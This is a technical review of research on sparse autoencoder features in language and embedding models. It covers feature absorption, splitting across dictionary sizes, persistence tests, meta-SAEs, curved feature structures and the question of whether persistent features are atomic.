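Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested whether SAEs have features for the first letter of a token. They used Google's Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. They gave the model examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then asked it about a new word. For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations. No SAE feature detected the letters as well as the probes did.

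One feature for words starting with "s" had an F1 of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". A feature for variants of the word "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for "s", about a fifth of the main feature's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction. Setting its activation to zero greatly weakened the model's prediction that the word starts with "s", but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the part of the feature's direction that lies along the probe. The model still represents the first letter of "short", but the SAE encodes it in the feature for the word instead of the general "s" feature.

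Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and they measure it for each letter in four steps:

1. Find the SAE feature that best detects the letter. Add further features if each raises F1 by more than 0.03, since the letter may have split into, say, a feature for "L" and one for "l".
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features activates.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much setting each active feature to zero would hurt the model's answer.
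4. Count an absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next feature's effect by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly. It probably understates absorption, because it misses cases where several features share the absorption or where the main feature still activates weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of the model's 26, because by then the model has copied the first letter to a later position in the prompt.

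Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, at higher rates in wider or sparser SAEs. The effect of width makes sense, since a larger dictionary has room for more single-word features, each of which can take cases away from the letter feature. Allowing more active features reduced absorption but made the letter features less precise. The best sparsity level also differed between letters, and rare letters such as "z" did best in the sparsest SAEs. They conclude that changing dictionary size or sparsity is not enough to solve the problem.

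*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) later adapted the absorption metric to work at every layer and to count partial absorption and absorption by several features. It tested over 200 SAEs with about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Matryoshka SAEs, the type used in Gemma Scope 2, train several nested dictionaries at once and had the best scores. This supports the idea that ordinary training causes absorption and that a different training objective can reduce it.

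### Why absorption pays

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four directions, enough for one per feature. The parent feature was present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%. When the features were independent, the SAE learned all four perfectly. When the child occurred only together with the parent, the SAE still learned the parent's direction but didn't activate it when the child was present. The direction it learned for the child was the sum of the parent and child directions.

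This SAE had an L1 penalty on its activations. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both features are present, $p_{10}$ the probability that only the parent is, and $\delta$ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The reconstruction is perfect for any $\delta$, but the average sum of the two activations is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

In the example, the sum falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. This assumes the child's direction can grow longer as it absorbs the parent. If training fixes its length at one, the sum falls only to 0.27. The incentive for absorption doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. Weakening the penalty doesn't remove it either, because any positive penalty favours absorption when the reconstruction is equally good.

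For TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty, the case is weaker. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 features with $k=2$. Ten of the features each appeared in 15% of inputs, the parent appeared in 40%, and the child appeared in 60% of the inputs that had the parent. The average input therefore had 2.14 features, slightly more than $k$. Absorbing the parent into the child lowers the average to 1.90, which is below $k$. The experiment shows that a TopK SAE can absorb features when $k$ is slightly too small, but not whether it would do so when $k$ is large enough.

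### Prefixes, cities and species

Peng and colleagues tested their prediction about parents and children on three collections of labelled texts, using the embedding SAEs of all nine sizes.

| Collection | Texts | Categories, from broad to narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Word prefixes | The 200,000 most frequent English words | 26 first letters, 216 two-letter prefixes |
| Cities | Questions about 69,182 cities | 6 continents, 87 countries |
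| Species | 382,781 scientific and common names | 4 kingdoms, 12 phyla, 33 classes, 131 orders, 276 families, 43 genera |

Every category had at least 100 words, cities or species. For cities, the embedded text was a question such as "what continent is Lagos in", because SAEs of every size failed to detect the continent reliably without the question.

The average F1 generally rose with dictionary size, and at every level of all three hierarchies it was highest at size 65,536 or 131,072. This is evidence against larger dictionaries only exchanging broad features for narrow ones, which should have lowered the scores for first letters, continents and kingdoms while raising those for prefixes, countries and genera. Larger SAEs also recovered both concepts in more parent-child pairs, using a different feature for each.

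Peng and colleagues count a category as recovered if its F1 is above 0.6. A feature that makes no wrong selections reaches 0.6 with a recall of just 43%, so a recovered parent category may still have lost more than half of its cases. The averages combine both embedding models and all the categories at a level, so they can rise even if some categories get worse.

Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of broader and narrower features in the largest Gemini SAE. This is further evidence, this time without labels, that both kinds coexist. One chain goes from food to potatoes to hash browns. But the broader feature can be inactive on up to 30% of the texts where the narrower one is active, so these pairs can include moderate absorption.

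### How the letter "a" splits and returns

For some letters, F1 falls as the dictionary grows and then rises again. Peng and colleagues call this mesoscale feature splitting, because it happens at middle sizes. They examine the letter "a" most closely. They take the features of the largest Gemini SAE that best detect "a" and its two-letter prefixes, treat their directions as stand-ins for atoms, and write the directions of smaller SAEs as weighted sums of those stand-ins.

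The table gives the main parts of each direction and the feature's recall on held-out words with four of the prefixes.

| Size | Direction | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.91 a + 0.11 as + 0.08 ab + 0.03 ap + 0.02 ah | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 0.92 a + 0.10 ah | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | 0.85 ab + 0.36 a | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | 0.84 ap + 0.34 a | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
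| 2,048 | 0.79 as + 0.36 a | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 131,072 | a | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | ah | 87% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | ab | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | ap | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 131,072 | as | 3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

At size 512, one feature selects 1,105 of the 1,157 test words with these four prefixes. At size 2,048, three composite features, each combining "a" with a two-letter prefix, take over most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words. The feature that best detects "a" now selects only 426 words. It still points in nearly the same direction, so this looks much like the absorption of "starts with s" by "short". At size 131,072, a general "a" feature selects 1,111 of the words, and each of the four prefixes also has its own feature.

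The directions in the largest SAE are pure because they define the stand-ins, so their purity in the table isn't evidence that they are atoms. The recall figures don't depend on the choice of stand-ins. They measure how often each feature activates on words that weren't used to select it.

A single letter in a single training run could still be misleading. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured how much scores vary when researchers evaluate the same SAE repeatedly. When one feature had to detect a concept, the average accuracy over five datasets could differ between two evaluations by up to about 0.035 through chance alone, compared with 0.004 over 113 datasets. By that standard, the averages over many categories are more reliable than the curve for one letter. The loss for "a" is far too large to be this kind of noise, and Peng and colleagues find the same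 dip for other letters. But they trained only one SAE for most sizes, and a different seed might split different letters.

### A family with one, two or three directions

Peng and colleagues explain the dip with a family of one parent, "pet", and two children, "cat" and "dog". Suppose the three atoms are perpendicular, half of the texts about pets are about cats and the other half are about dogs, and each atom present has strength 1. The result depends on how many directions the SAE has available for the family.

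| Directions available | What the SAE learns | Active per text | Squared error | Is there a feature active for all pets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Two | (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Three | pet, cat and dog | 2 | 0 | Yes |

With one direction, the SAE learns a blend that is mostly "pet" and is active for all pets. With two, it can represent each kind of text exactly, but neither feature is active for all pets. With three, it can have separate features for the parent and both children. The features for "a" followed this sequence, except that a feature for the leftover words also remained at size 2,048.

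Moving from two directions to three wouldn't improve the SAE in this example, because two directions already reconstruct every text perfectly and need only one active feature per text instead of two. The third direction becomes useful only if the strengths vary. For example, a text with 3 units of "pet" and 1 of "cat" has a squared length of 10. Even with both composites active, the smallest squared error is 1.33. Separate directions for "pet" and "cat" reduce the error to zero.

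But an SAE with three directions could also learn "pet", "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", which is the pattern that Chanin and colleagues found. It would write a text with $p$ units of "pet" and $c$ units of "cat" as

$$p\,\text{pet} + c\,\text{cat} = (p-c)\,\text{pet} + c\,(\text{pet}+\text{cat}).$$

This works only if $p$ is at least $c$, because activations can't be negative. Absorption increases the error on any texts that have more "cat" than "pet". Peng and colleagues allow the child to be stronger than the parent, and they identify this as an important difference in their assumptions.

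In the main toy example of Chanin and colleagues, both features always had strength 1, so absorption added no reconstruction error. When they let the parent's strength vary slightly, the SAE still absorbed it. The SAE's feature for the parent activated weakly to correct the total when the parent was strong, and turned off when the parent was weak. So some variation in strength is not enough to prevent absorption under an L1 penalty. It would help to know how often a child is much stronger than its parent in real embeddings, but measuring that requires knowing the atoms.

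### Dictionary size or k?

The dip disappears when Peng and colleagues give the smaller SAEs the same $k$ as the largest ones. They suggest that feature splitting may result mainly from a $k$ that is too small. This result fits the explanation above, because a composite lets the SAE use one fewer active feature, which matters less when it can use 128. It also agrees with Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser SAEs absorb more.

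This weakens the evidence that a larger dictionary brings lost features back. In the main experiment, $k$ rises with dictionary size, and the two sizes with the best average recovery are also the only two with $k=128$. A broad feature could return because the dictionary has grown, because $k$ has risen, or both. But if a suitable $k$ prevents the loss, that would support the view that features persist across dictionary sizes.

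The check with $k=128$ covers only five sizes: 512, 4,096, 32,768, 65,536 and 131,072. It skips 2,048, where the "a" feature has clearly split, so it could miss a brief dip there.

The prefix directions are also less similar in the larger dictionary. If each direction contains part of "a", they should resemble each other, and the resemblance should fade once "a" has its own feature. Peng and colleagues compared the 22 distinct features that best detect "a" and its two-letter prefixes in two Gemini SAEs. The median cosine between them was 0.144 at size 32,768 and 0.008 at size 131,072. The composites at size 2,048 each contain about 0.36 of "a", so if the stand-ins are perpendicular, two composites should have a cosine of about $0.36^2$, or 0.13. The median of 0.144 is close to this, which suggests that the prefix directions at size 32,768 still share a similar amount of "a".

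But $k$ also doubled between these two SAEs, from 64 to 128. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in *Sparse but Wrong* that setting $k$ too low makes learned directions resemble each other, so the fall in cosine can't be attributed to dictionary size alone either.

The two groups therefore agree about sparsity but still disagree about width. Chanin and colleagues compared only two widths, and their SAEs could be in the middle range where Peng and colleagues expect splitting. A weakness of this defence is that any SAE that splits its features could be called "not large enough yet". The Gemma Scope SAEs also have no fixed $k$. Their training penalises active features, so an incentive to absorb remains at any width. Features are less sensitive in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 1 million features than in those with 65,000, which is a reason to doubt that width alone brings broad features back in these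 SAEs.

### Features that fail the persistence test and come back

Because persistence requires a match in every larger SAE, a feature that splits at middle sizes fails the test even if it returns later. The "a" feature of the size-512 SAE would probably fail this way when matched by activation. Its counterpart at size 2,048 selects about 37% of the words in the table, and a rare feature that keeps this share of its cases would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.37}$, or 0.61, with the original. The real test uses the whole training corpus instead of single words, so the exact value could differ. The concept is easy to detect again at size 131,072, but the feature would already have failed the activation test at a smaller size.

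The same feature would probably pass at size 2,048 if features were matched by direction. The best "a" features at sizes 512 and 2,048 consist mostly of the largest SAE's "a" direction, with weights of 0.91 and 0.92. Because the stand-in directions are nearly perpendicular, these weights should be close to cosine similarities, well above the threshold of 0.7. Counting persistent features by direction can therefore include a feature that misses most of its cases at some sizes.

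For broad concepts, persistence by activation can therefore underestimate what the largest dictionaries contain, while persistence by direction can overestimate how well the concepts survive at intermediate sizes. Some of the gap between the two measures for the size-4,096 Gemini SAE may come from features that larger SAEs partly absorb while keeping their directions.

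## Why a persistent feature may still not be atomic

Suppose researchers settled every question about measurement and agreed that 70% of a small SAE's features persist. They would still need an argument to get from "persistent" to "atomic". The tempting one has three steps:

1. If atoms exist and training is good enough, the most common atoms appear in every larger SAE.
2. Many features do appear in every larger SAE.
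3. Those features are therefore atoms.

Persistence across dictionary sizes doesn't prove that a feature is atomic, because a feature could persist for other reasons. Peng and colleagues don't claim that it does. They call the atomic theory promising, and they note that one could take the strength of their uniqueness theorem as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

### How much support persistence gives

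Persistence can still be evidence for atoms. By Bayes' rule, how much it should raise anyone's confidence depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{persistence}\mid\text{atoms exist})}{P(\text{persistence}\mid\text{no atoms exist})}.$$

The simulations with known atoms suggest that the numerator of this fraction is high. The denominator is harder to estimate because embeddings could lack atoms in many ways. Peng and colleagues have one rival view in mind, that features are unstable and only get narrower as dictionaries grow. Persistence of 70% would be very surprising if that were true, so the result is strong evidence against that view, but it may not be evidence against others. One way to estimate the denominator would be to generate artificial vectors with the same averages and correlations as real embeddings but no sparse structure, train the same nine SAEs on them, and count the persistent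 features.

The same reasoning applies to individual features. Suppose 95% of the atoms in a small SAE persist, which is roughly what the simulations found, and a share $c$ of the composites also persist. If a share $s$ of the SAE's features are atoms, then

$$0.95\,s + c\,(1-s) = 0.726,$$

where 0.726 is the measured persistence for the Gemini SAE of size 4,096. Solving for $s$ gives the share of persistent features that are atoms.

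| Share of composites that persist ($c$) | Share of all features that are atoms | Share of persistent features that are atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76% | 100% |
| 30% | 66% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 66% |
| 70% | 10% | 14% |

The same measurement is compatible with nearly all persistent features being atoms or with very few being atoms. The true share depends on how often composites persist, which nobody has measured.

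### Taking features apart with a meta-SAE

The most direct way to look for composite features is to try to decompose them. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They used the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs and reconstructed each from about four of 2,304 meta-features. Because 49,152 vectors is very little training data, they trained on the full set 2,000 times.

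| Feature | Labels of its meta-features |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities, words starting with "R", Ireland, sports leagues, activities and actions |
| Android | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

To check whether such decompositions are meaningful, they gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, the labels of a feature's meta-features and asked which of five features they described. It answered correctly for 73% of 1,000 randomly chosen features, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the four wrong options were random features, so one relevant label would often be enough to find the right answer. For example, the label "scientists" would distinguish a feature for Einstein from one for semicolons. The test shows that meta-features capture some of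 a feature's meaning, but perhaps not all of it.

The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance in the directions. This is far above chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a random vector's squared length in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The almost half that remains unexplained could be noise or something specific to Einstein that no other feature shares.

A feature can also share a component with others and still be an atom as Peng and colleagues define it. Suppose 20 features represent individual physicists, and each is the sum of 0.6 times a common unit direction and 0.8 times a unit direction of its own, with all 21 directions perpendicular. A meta-SAE would find the common direction, which makes up 36% of each feature's squared length. Yet the 20 features satisfy the isometry property with $\gamma = 0.8$, and they are the atoms because splitting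 off the common part would require 21 directions, and one more active direction for every text that mentions a physicist.

Leask and colleagues also found that the meta-features resemble the features of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. When they replaced each meta-feature's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. The large SAE's features therefore look like combinations of a small SAE's features. This is evidence that the large SAE's many new features are not atomic, but if anything it supports the view that the small SAE's features are, since they are the parts being combined.

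Persistent features come from small SAEs. If a persistent feature has a near-copy among the 49,152 directions, the meta-SAE might rebuild it from a single meta-feature but need several for a typical new feature. The published results combine all features, so they don't show whether this happens. Counting meta-features separately for persistent and other features would give a first estimate of how many persistent features are composites. There doesn't seem to be a published meta-SAE for the persistent features of an embedding model, although Peng and colleagues already have the SAEs needed to train one.

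How easily features decompose depends partly on how the SAE was trained. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 large together with a small meta-SAE, and penalised the SAE whenever the meta-SAE could easily rebuild its directions. Compared with those of an identical SAE trained alone, its features scored 7.5% lower on a measure of how much they occur together and 7.6% higher on automated interpretability. Replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the language model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the SAE trained alone. These differences are modest, but they suggest that two dictionaries can reconstruct activations about equally well while one has features that are harder to decompose.

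### When composites persist and atoms don't

An SAE may learn composites even when the features in them are independent. In the example of coloured shapes, every colour occurs with every shape, but an L1 penalty still favours a single "blue square" feature because it needs less total activation than separate "blue" and "square" features. Leask and colleagues cite work that predicted this effect of the sparsity penalty, including Anders and colleagues (2024), whose SAEs found composed features in small toy models.

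A composite feature can pass the persistence test while the atoms it combines fail it. Suppose an SAE of size 512 has features for three colours and three shapes, and an SAE of size 4,096 has replaced them with features for the nine combinations. Training larger SAEs with the same penalty would not push them back to separate colours and shapes, and with only nine combinations to learn, "blue square" can appear in all of them, which makes it persistent at size 4,096. The atoms, such as "blue" and "square", fail at size 512 when matched by activation. If the nine combinations are equally common, each covers only a third of an atom's cases, which gives a correlation of roughly $\sqrt{1/3}$, or 0.58. When matched by direction with a threshold of 0.7, the atoms narrowly pass, because "blue" has a cosine of 0.707 with an equal mix of "blue" and "square". The test would then count "blue" as persistent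 although none of the larger SAEs has a feature for it. The composites might also fail by activation if the data had further attributes to combine, such as size, because "large blue square" could then replace "blue square".

Peng and colleagues reply that composites result from having too few directions or active features, which is also how they explain the Claude 3 Sonnet features. Too few active features may also explain the composites in the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 directions. It used about 42 features per input, well below the roughly 200 that *Sparse but Wrong* suggests for two other small language models. A shortage of directions is less likely, because the SAE had 64 directions for every coordinate of GPT-2's vectors, compared with 43 in the largest Gemini SAE.

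This reply suits TopK SAEs better than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, because even a weak L1 penalty rewards combining features. The reply is also hard to test, since nobody knows how many atoms a text contains and one could blame any composite on a $k$ that was too small. Researchers could test it more specifically by training SAEs of one size with $k$ from 32 to 512 and a meta-SAE on each. If the reply is right, the features should become harder to decompose as $k$ rises, at least until $k$ reaches the true number of atoms.

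### The "transform" feature

Peng and colleagues decompose features in the opposite direction, writing a small SAE's feature as a mixture of features from a larger one. Their main example is a feature in the Gemini SAE of size 4,096 that activates on a list of mathematical transforms, on Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, and on a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons (the robots in the Transformers films).

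To decompose it, they searched the 131,072 directions of the largest Gemini SAE for the one most similar to the feature's direction. They then found the direction most similar to the remainder, recalculated all the weights, and repeated this until the squared error was below 0.05. This took 17 directions, and their weighted mixture has a cosine of 0.975 with the original. The best 17 of 131,072 random directions would capture only about 10% of a vector's squared length, so chance does not explain such a close fit. These are the five largest positive weights.

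| Feature in the largest SAE | Weight | Example of a text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| The word "transform" | 0.676 | "what is oncogenic transformation" |
| The Transformers franchise | 0.196 | "who does optimus prime fight in transformers autobots" |
| Change | 0.167 | "how do i change my azure subscription?" |
| Electrical transformers | 0.162 | "how does transformer work" |
| Combined geometric transformations | 0.059 | Instructions for rotating a vector around a point |

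Many texts that activate the "change" feature in the largest SAE do not activate the "transform" feature in the smaller SAE, even though "change" is part of the "transform" feature's direction.

Peng and colleagues don't report whether this composite, the clearest example in their paper, is itself persistent, but it may have a match in the largest SAE. Some of the 17 directions must overlap. If all were perpendicular, the search would have found the largest weights first, and 17 weights of these sizes would account for at most 60% of the squared length, but the fit accounts for 95%. Without overlap, each weight would equal a cosine, and the best match, "transform", would be at 0.676, just below the threshold of 0.7. The overlap probably raises that cosine above the threshold.

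Using the decomposition as evidence of atoms is also circular, because it treats the largest SAE's features as the atoms. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, calling those features "proxies, rather than certified atomic directions". They trained no larger SAE, so they can't test whether these features persist, and they didn't retrain the largest SAE with a second seed. Its "transform" feature activates on texts about cancer, quantum mechanics and the boundaries of tectonic plates. This feature might be an atom for the word or a mixture that a still larger SAE would divide.

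We can't determine algebraically which features are basic. If a composite is $m = (a+b)/\sqrt2$, then $a = \sqrt2\,m - b$, so $a$ and $m$ can each be written in terms of the other and $b$. Allowing only positive weights would break this symmetry, because recovering $a$ from $m$ requires subtracting $b$, but the 17-term fit allows negative weights.

The activations are better evidence. The question about Autobots activates the franchise feature at 0.242 and the electrical transformer feature at 0.032, and it doesn't activate the other three features. The larger SAE therefore distinguishes meanings that the smaller one merges. However, Peng and colleagues selected these texts by hand and present them as illustrations, not as a measurement of how often the features are this selective.

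### Concepts that nearly always occur together

If two atoms are present in exactly the same texts, no SAE can learn to separate them, as Peng and colleagues point out. Atoms that are almost inseparable can also stay merged for a long time. Suppose two perpendicular atoms, both of strength 1, occur in 1% of texts, and in 2% of those texts only one of them is present. An SAE with a single direction for the pair makes a squared error of 0.5 on each text that has only one. Giving each atom its own direction would therefore reduce the average error by

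$$0.01 \times 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.0001.$$

Using the extra direction for a new atom of strength 1 reduces the error more than splitting the pair would, if the new atom is present in more than one text in 10,000. An SAE that minimises error should therefore keep the pair merged until it has learned every atom more common than that, so the composite could persist through several doublings of dictionary size. If the strengths of the two atoms vary independently, the merged direction fits poorly even when both are present, and the SAE should separate them sooner.

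Repeated wording is a likely source of such pairs. For example, the standard sentence about a 2,000-calorie diet always mentions percentages and diets together, though they are separate ideas.

Training on different texts helps only if some of the texts contain one concept without the other, so even a feature that matches across datasets can combine two concepts. A researcher who suspects this can write texts that contain only one of the concepts, embed them, and check whether the feature still activates.

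### A shared training recipe

All the SAEs in the persistence test for a given embedding model have the same type of encoder, use TopK, and train on the same texts. If these shared choices tend to produce certain mixtures, those mixtures may appear at every dictionary size. The test varies only the dictionary size, the random starting weights and, to some extent, $k$, so it can only reveal features that depend on those settings.

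Some features also match between the two embedding models. Peng and colleagues matched about 11,000 by activation at a threshold of 0.7, which is 8% of each of the largest dictionaries. At the looser threshold of 0.5, the matches include features for trade tariffs and trigonometric half-angle identities. Peng and colleagues suggest that some atoms may be "platonic", meaning that different models share them because they describe the world, or at least human writing.

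These matches are hard to explain as quirks of one embedding model. But the texts and the training recipe are the same, so a composite feature caused by the texts or the recipe could appear in both models. Using several recipes would be a better test. If a feature appears in a TopK SAE, an SAE with an L1 penalty, and an SAE trained with the penalty Levinson uses against decomposable directions, it is less likely to be a by-product of one method.

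### Curved structures

Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. Hues and days of the year, for example, run in a cycle, and a model might represent them as points on a circle. An SAE can only cover a circle with separate directions, and those directions could persist across dictionary sizes without being atomic.

Suppose two SAEs each place four directions at right angles around a circle. However far one set is rotated relative to the other, all four features match at a threshold of 0.7, because each is within 45 degrees of one in the other set. The matches show that both SAEs found the circle, but the directions are arbitrary. A threshold of 0.8 would reject some of these matches. Accidental matches are less certain in structures with more dimensions.

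*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* asks how much of a dictionary such structures could take up. In its model, an SAE divides its $N$ directions among the features in the data so as to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $p_i$ is how common feature $i$ is, $n_i$ is the number of directions it gets, and $L_i$ is the loss that remains. An ordinary feature needs only one direction. For a curved one, the loss may keep falling slowly, in proportion to $n_i^{-\beta}$, as it gets more directions.

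When prevalence falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, every feature has the same slowly falling loss, and $\beta < \alpha$, the number of features the SAE finds grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. This happens because the SAE keeps adding directions to common curved features instead of learning rarer ones. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, doubling the dictionary yields only about 62% more features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million directions found just 3 million features.

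The study leaves open whether real SAEs behave like this. Its estimate of $\alpha$, about 0.5 to 0.7, is uncertain. It infers this range from the decline in how often Gemma Scope features activate, which has exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, but its own formula sets the exponent equal to $1+\alpha$, which would make $\alpha$ negative. The strongest evidence against the problem comes from artificial structures whose points vary in strength as well as position, as they probably do in real models. SAEs trained on these structures stopped benefiting from more directions at about two per dimension. Gemma Scope SAEs also had few of the nearly identical pairs of directions that densely covered curves would produce. In the one SAE where the researchers examined the closest pairs, one member of each pair never activated.

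Peng and colleagues argue that curved structures are compatible with atoms. They embedded the 366 dates of the year and took the activations of twelve month-related features from the largest Gemini SAE. They also embedded web colour codes, kept 374 fairly vivid ones, and took the activations of eight colour features. In both cases, a plot of the activations alone, without the features' directions, recovered the curved arrangement. The curve can therefore come from overlap between the activations of a few features. For example, if the features for neighbouring months are active on some of the same dates, the months form a chain, and December can link back to January.

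This shows that a small set of features can represent a curve, but not that they are the basic ones. Twelve is a natural number of features for months, but there is no obvious reason for exactly eight hues, and Peng and colleagues chose the features by exploring the data. If an SAE twice as large had 16 hue features, the original eight would look like arbitrary divisions of a continuous range, whereas if it had only the same eight, they would be better candidates for atoms. A first check would be to look for the same colours in the SAE of size 65,536.

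### Atom Theory and its stability score

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, claim to have found atoms without comparing dictionary sizes. They define atoms as a set of nearly perpendicular directions that can reconstruct every activation using only a few directions at a time. They measure the angles between directions with an inner product other than the standard dot product.

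Their reason is that a language model's behaviour doesn't fix the angles between its internal vectors. One can apply an invertible linear transformation to the final activations, compensate for it in the weights that read them, and get exactly the same predictions. Ordinary cosines would change. They therefore use

$$\langle u, v\rangle_S = u^\top S\,v, \qquad S = \big(\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]\big)^{-1},$$

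where the average is over 100,000 activations $k$ from Wikipedia text. This reduces the influence of directions in which activations are generally large.

The argument challenges matching token-activation features by cosine similarity. It applies less to text embeddings, because search engines compare those vectors directly, usually by cosine or dot product, so changing the angles between them would change the search results.

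Hu and colleagues support the new inner product by showing that the angles between activations for unrelated entities centre on 90 degrees under it, but not under the ordinary inner product. Almost any data would produce this result under the new inner product, whether or not atoms exist. If the activations come from the distribution used to estimate $S$, the average inner product of two independent activations is always below 1, while their average squared length equals the number of coordinates, often in the thousands, so the typical cosine is close to zero.

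Their stability score, $q^*$, also differs from persistence. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two units under the new inner product, and let $K$ be the largest number of units active at once. If

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1},$$

then no two combinations of up to $K$ units give the same vector. With $K = 8$, every cosine has to be below 0.067. Real units rarely satisfy this without exception, so $q^*$ is the highest quantile of the cosines and activation counts at which the condition still holds.

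| Units | Variance explained | Stability ($q^*$) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| Features of existing SAEs | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Proposed atoms | 99.90% | 99.85% |

The last row averages results for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. To find these atoms, Hu and colleagues trained SAEs on activations for about 20,000 named entities. The features in these SAEs activate only above a threshold.

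A high $q^*$ means that each vector has one sparse description in a given dictionary, but another training run may still produce a different dictionary. Principal components computed without subtracting the mean, for example, would score perfectly on both measures, because they are exactly perpendicular under the new inner product and together reconstruct every vector. (They would not qualify as atoms, because Hu and colleagues also require non-negative weights.) Yet in the experiments on embeddings, at most 15% of ordinary principal components matched across training mixtures.

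Hu and colleagues also find that good reconstruction requires a larger dictionary when there are more data, and conclude that the amount of data determines the number of atoms. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed set of atoms in the language model, but it is what one would expect if the SAE gave many entities their own directions. A direction for "Albert Einstein" could then qualify as an atom by this standard, even though a meta-SAE can partly decompose it into scientists, Germany and fame.

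### Rare atoms fail the test too

A feature can fail the persistence test and still be atomic. Under the recovery principle, small SAEs learn the common atoms first. An atom that first appears at size 65,536 is missing from every smaller SAE and can be matched in only one larger SAE. An atom that first appears at 131,072, the largest size, can't be tested at all. At least half of the features in the largest SAE have no one-to-one match in the next smaller one, so the test can't show whether they are atoms.

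An atom that a small SAE learns may not persist in a larger one. If the atom is near the limit of what the small SAE can learn, a larger SAE trained with a different seed may not learn it. At size 32,768, nearly half the Gemini features have no match when only the seed changes. A broad atom can also merge with its narrower children at intermediate dictionary sizes and reappear at larger ones.

A failure to persist is therefore more informative when the feature is common. Rare features often fail to persist whether or not they are atoms, but a common atom should rarely disappear if the recovery principle holds. The strongest candidates for composites are common features that recur when an SAE of the same size is retrained but have no match in larger SAEs. The smallest Gemini SAE has at least 167 features that recur but do not persist, and Peng and colleagues could check how many of these are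 composites by decomposing them in the same way as the "transform" feature.
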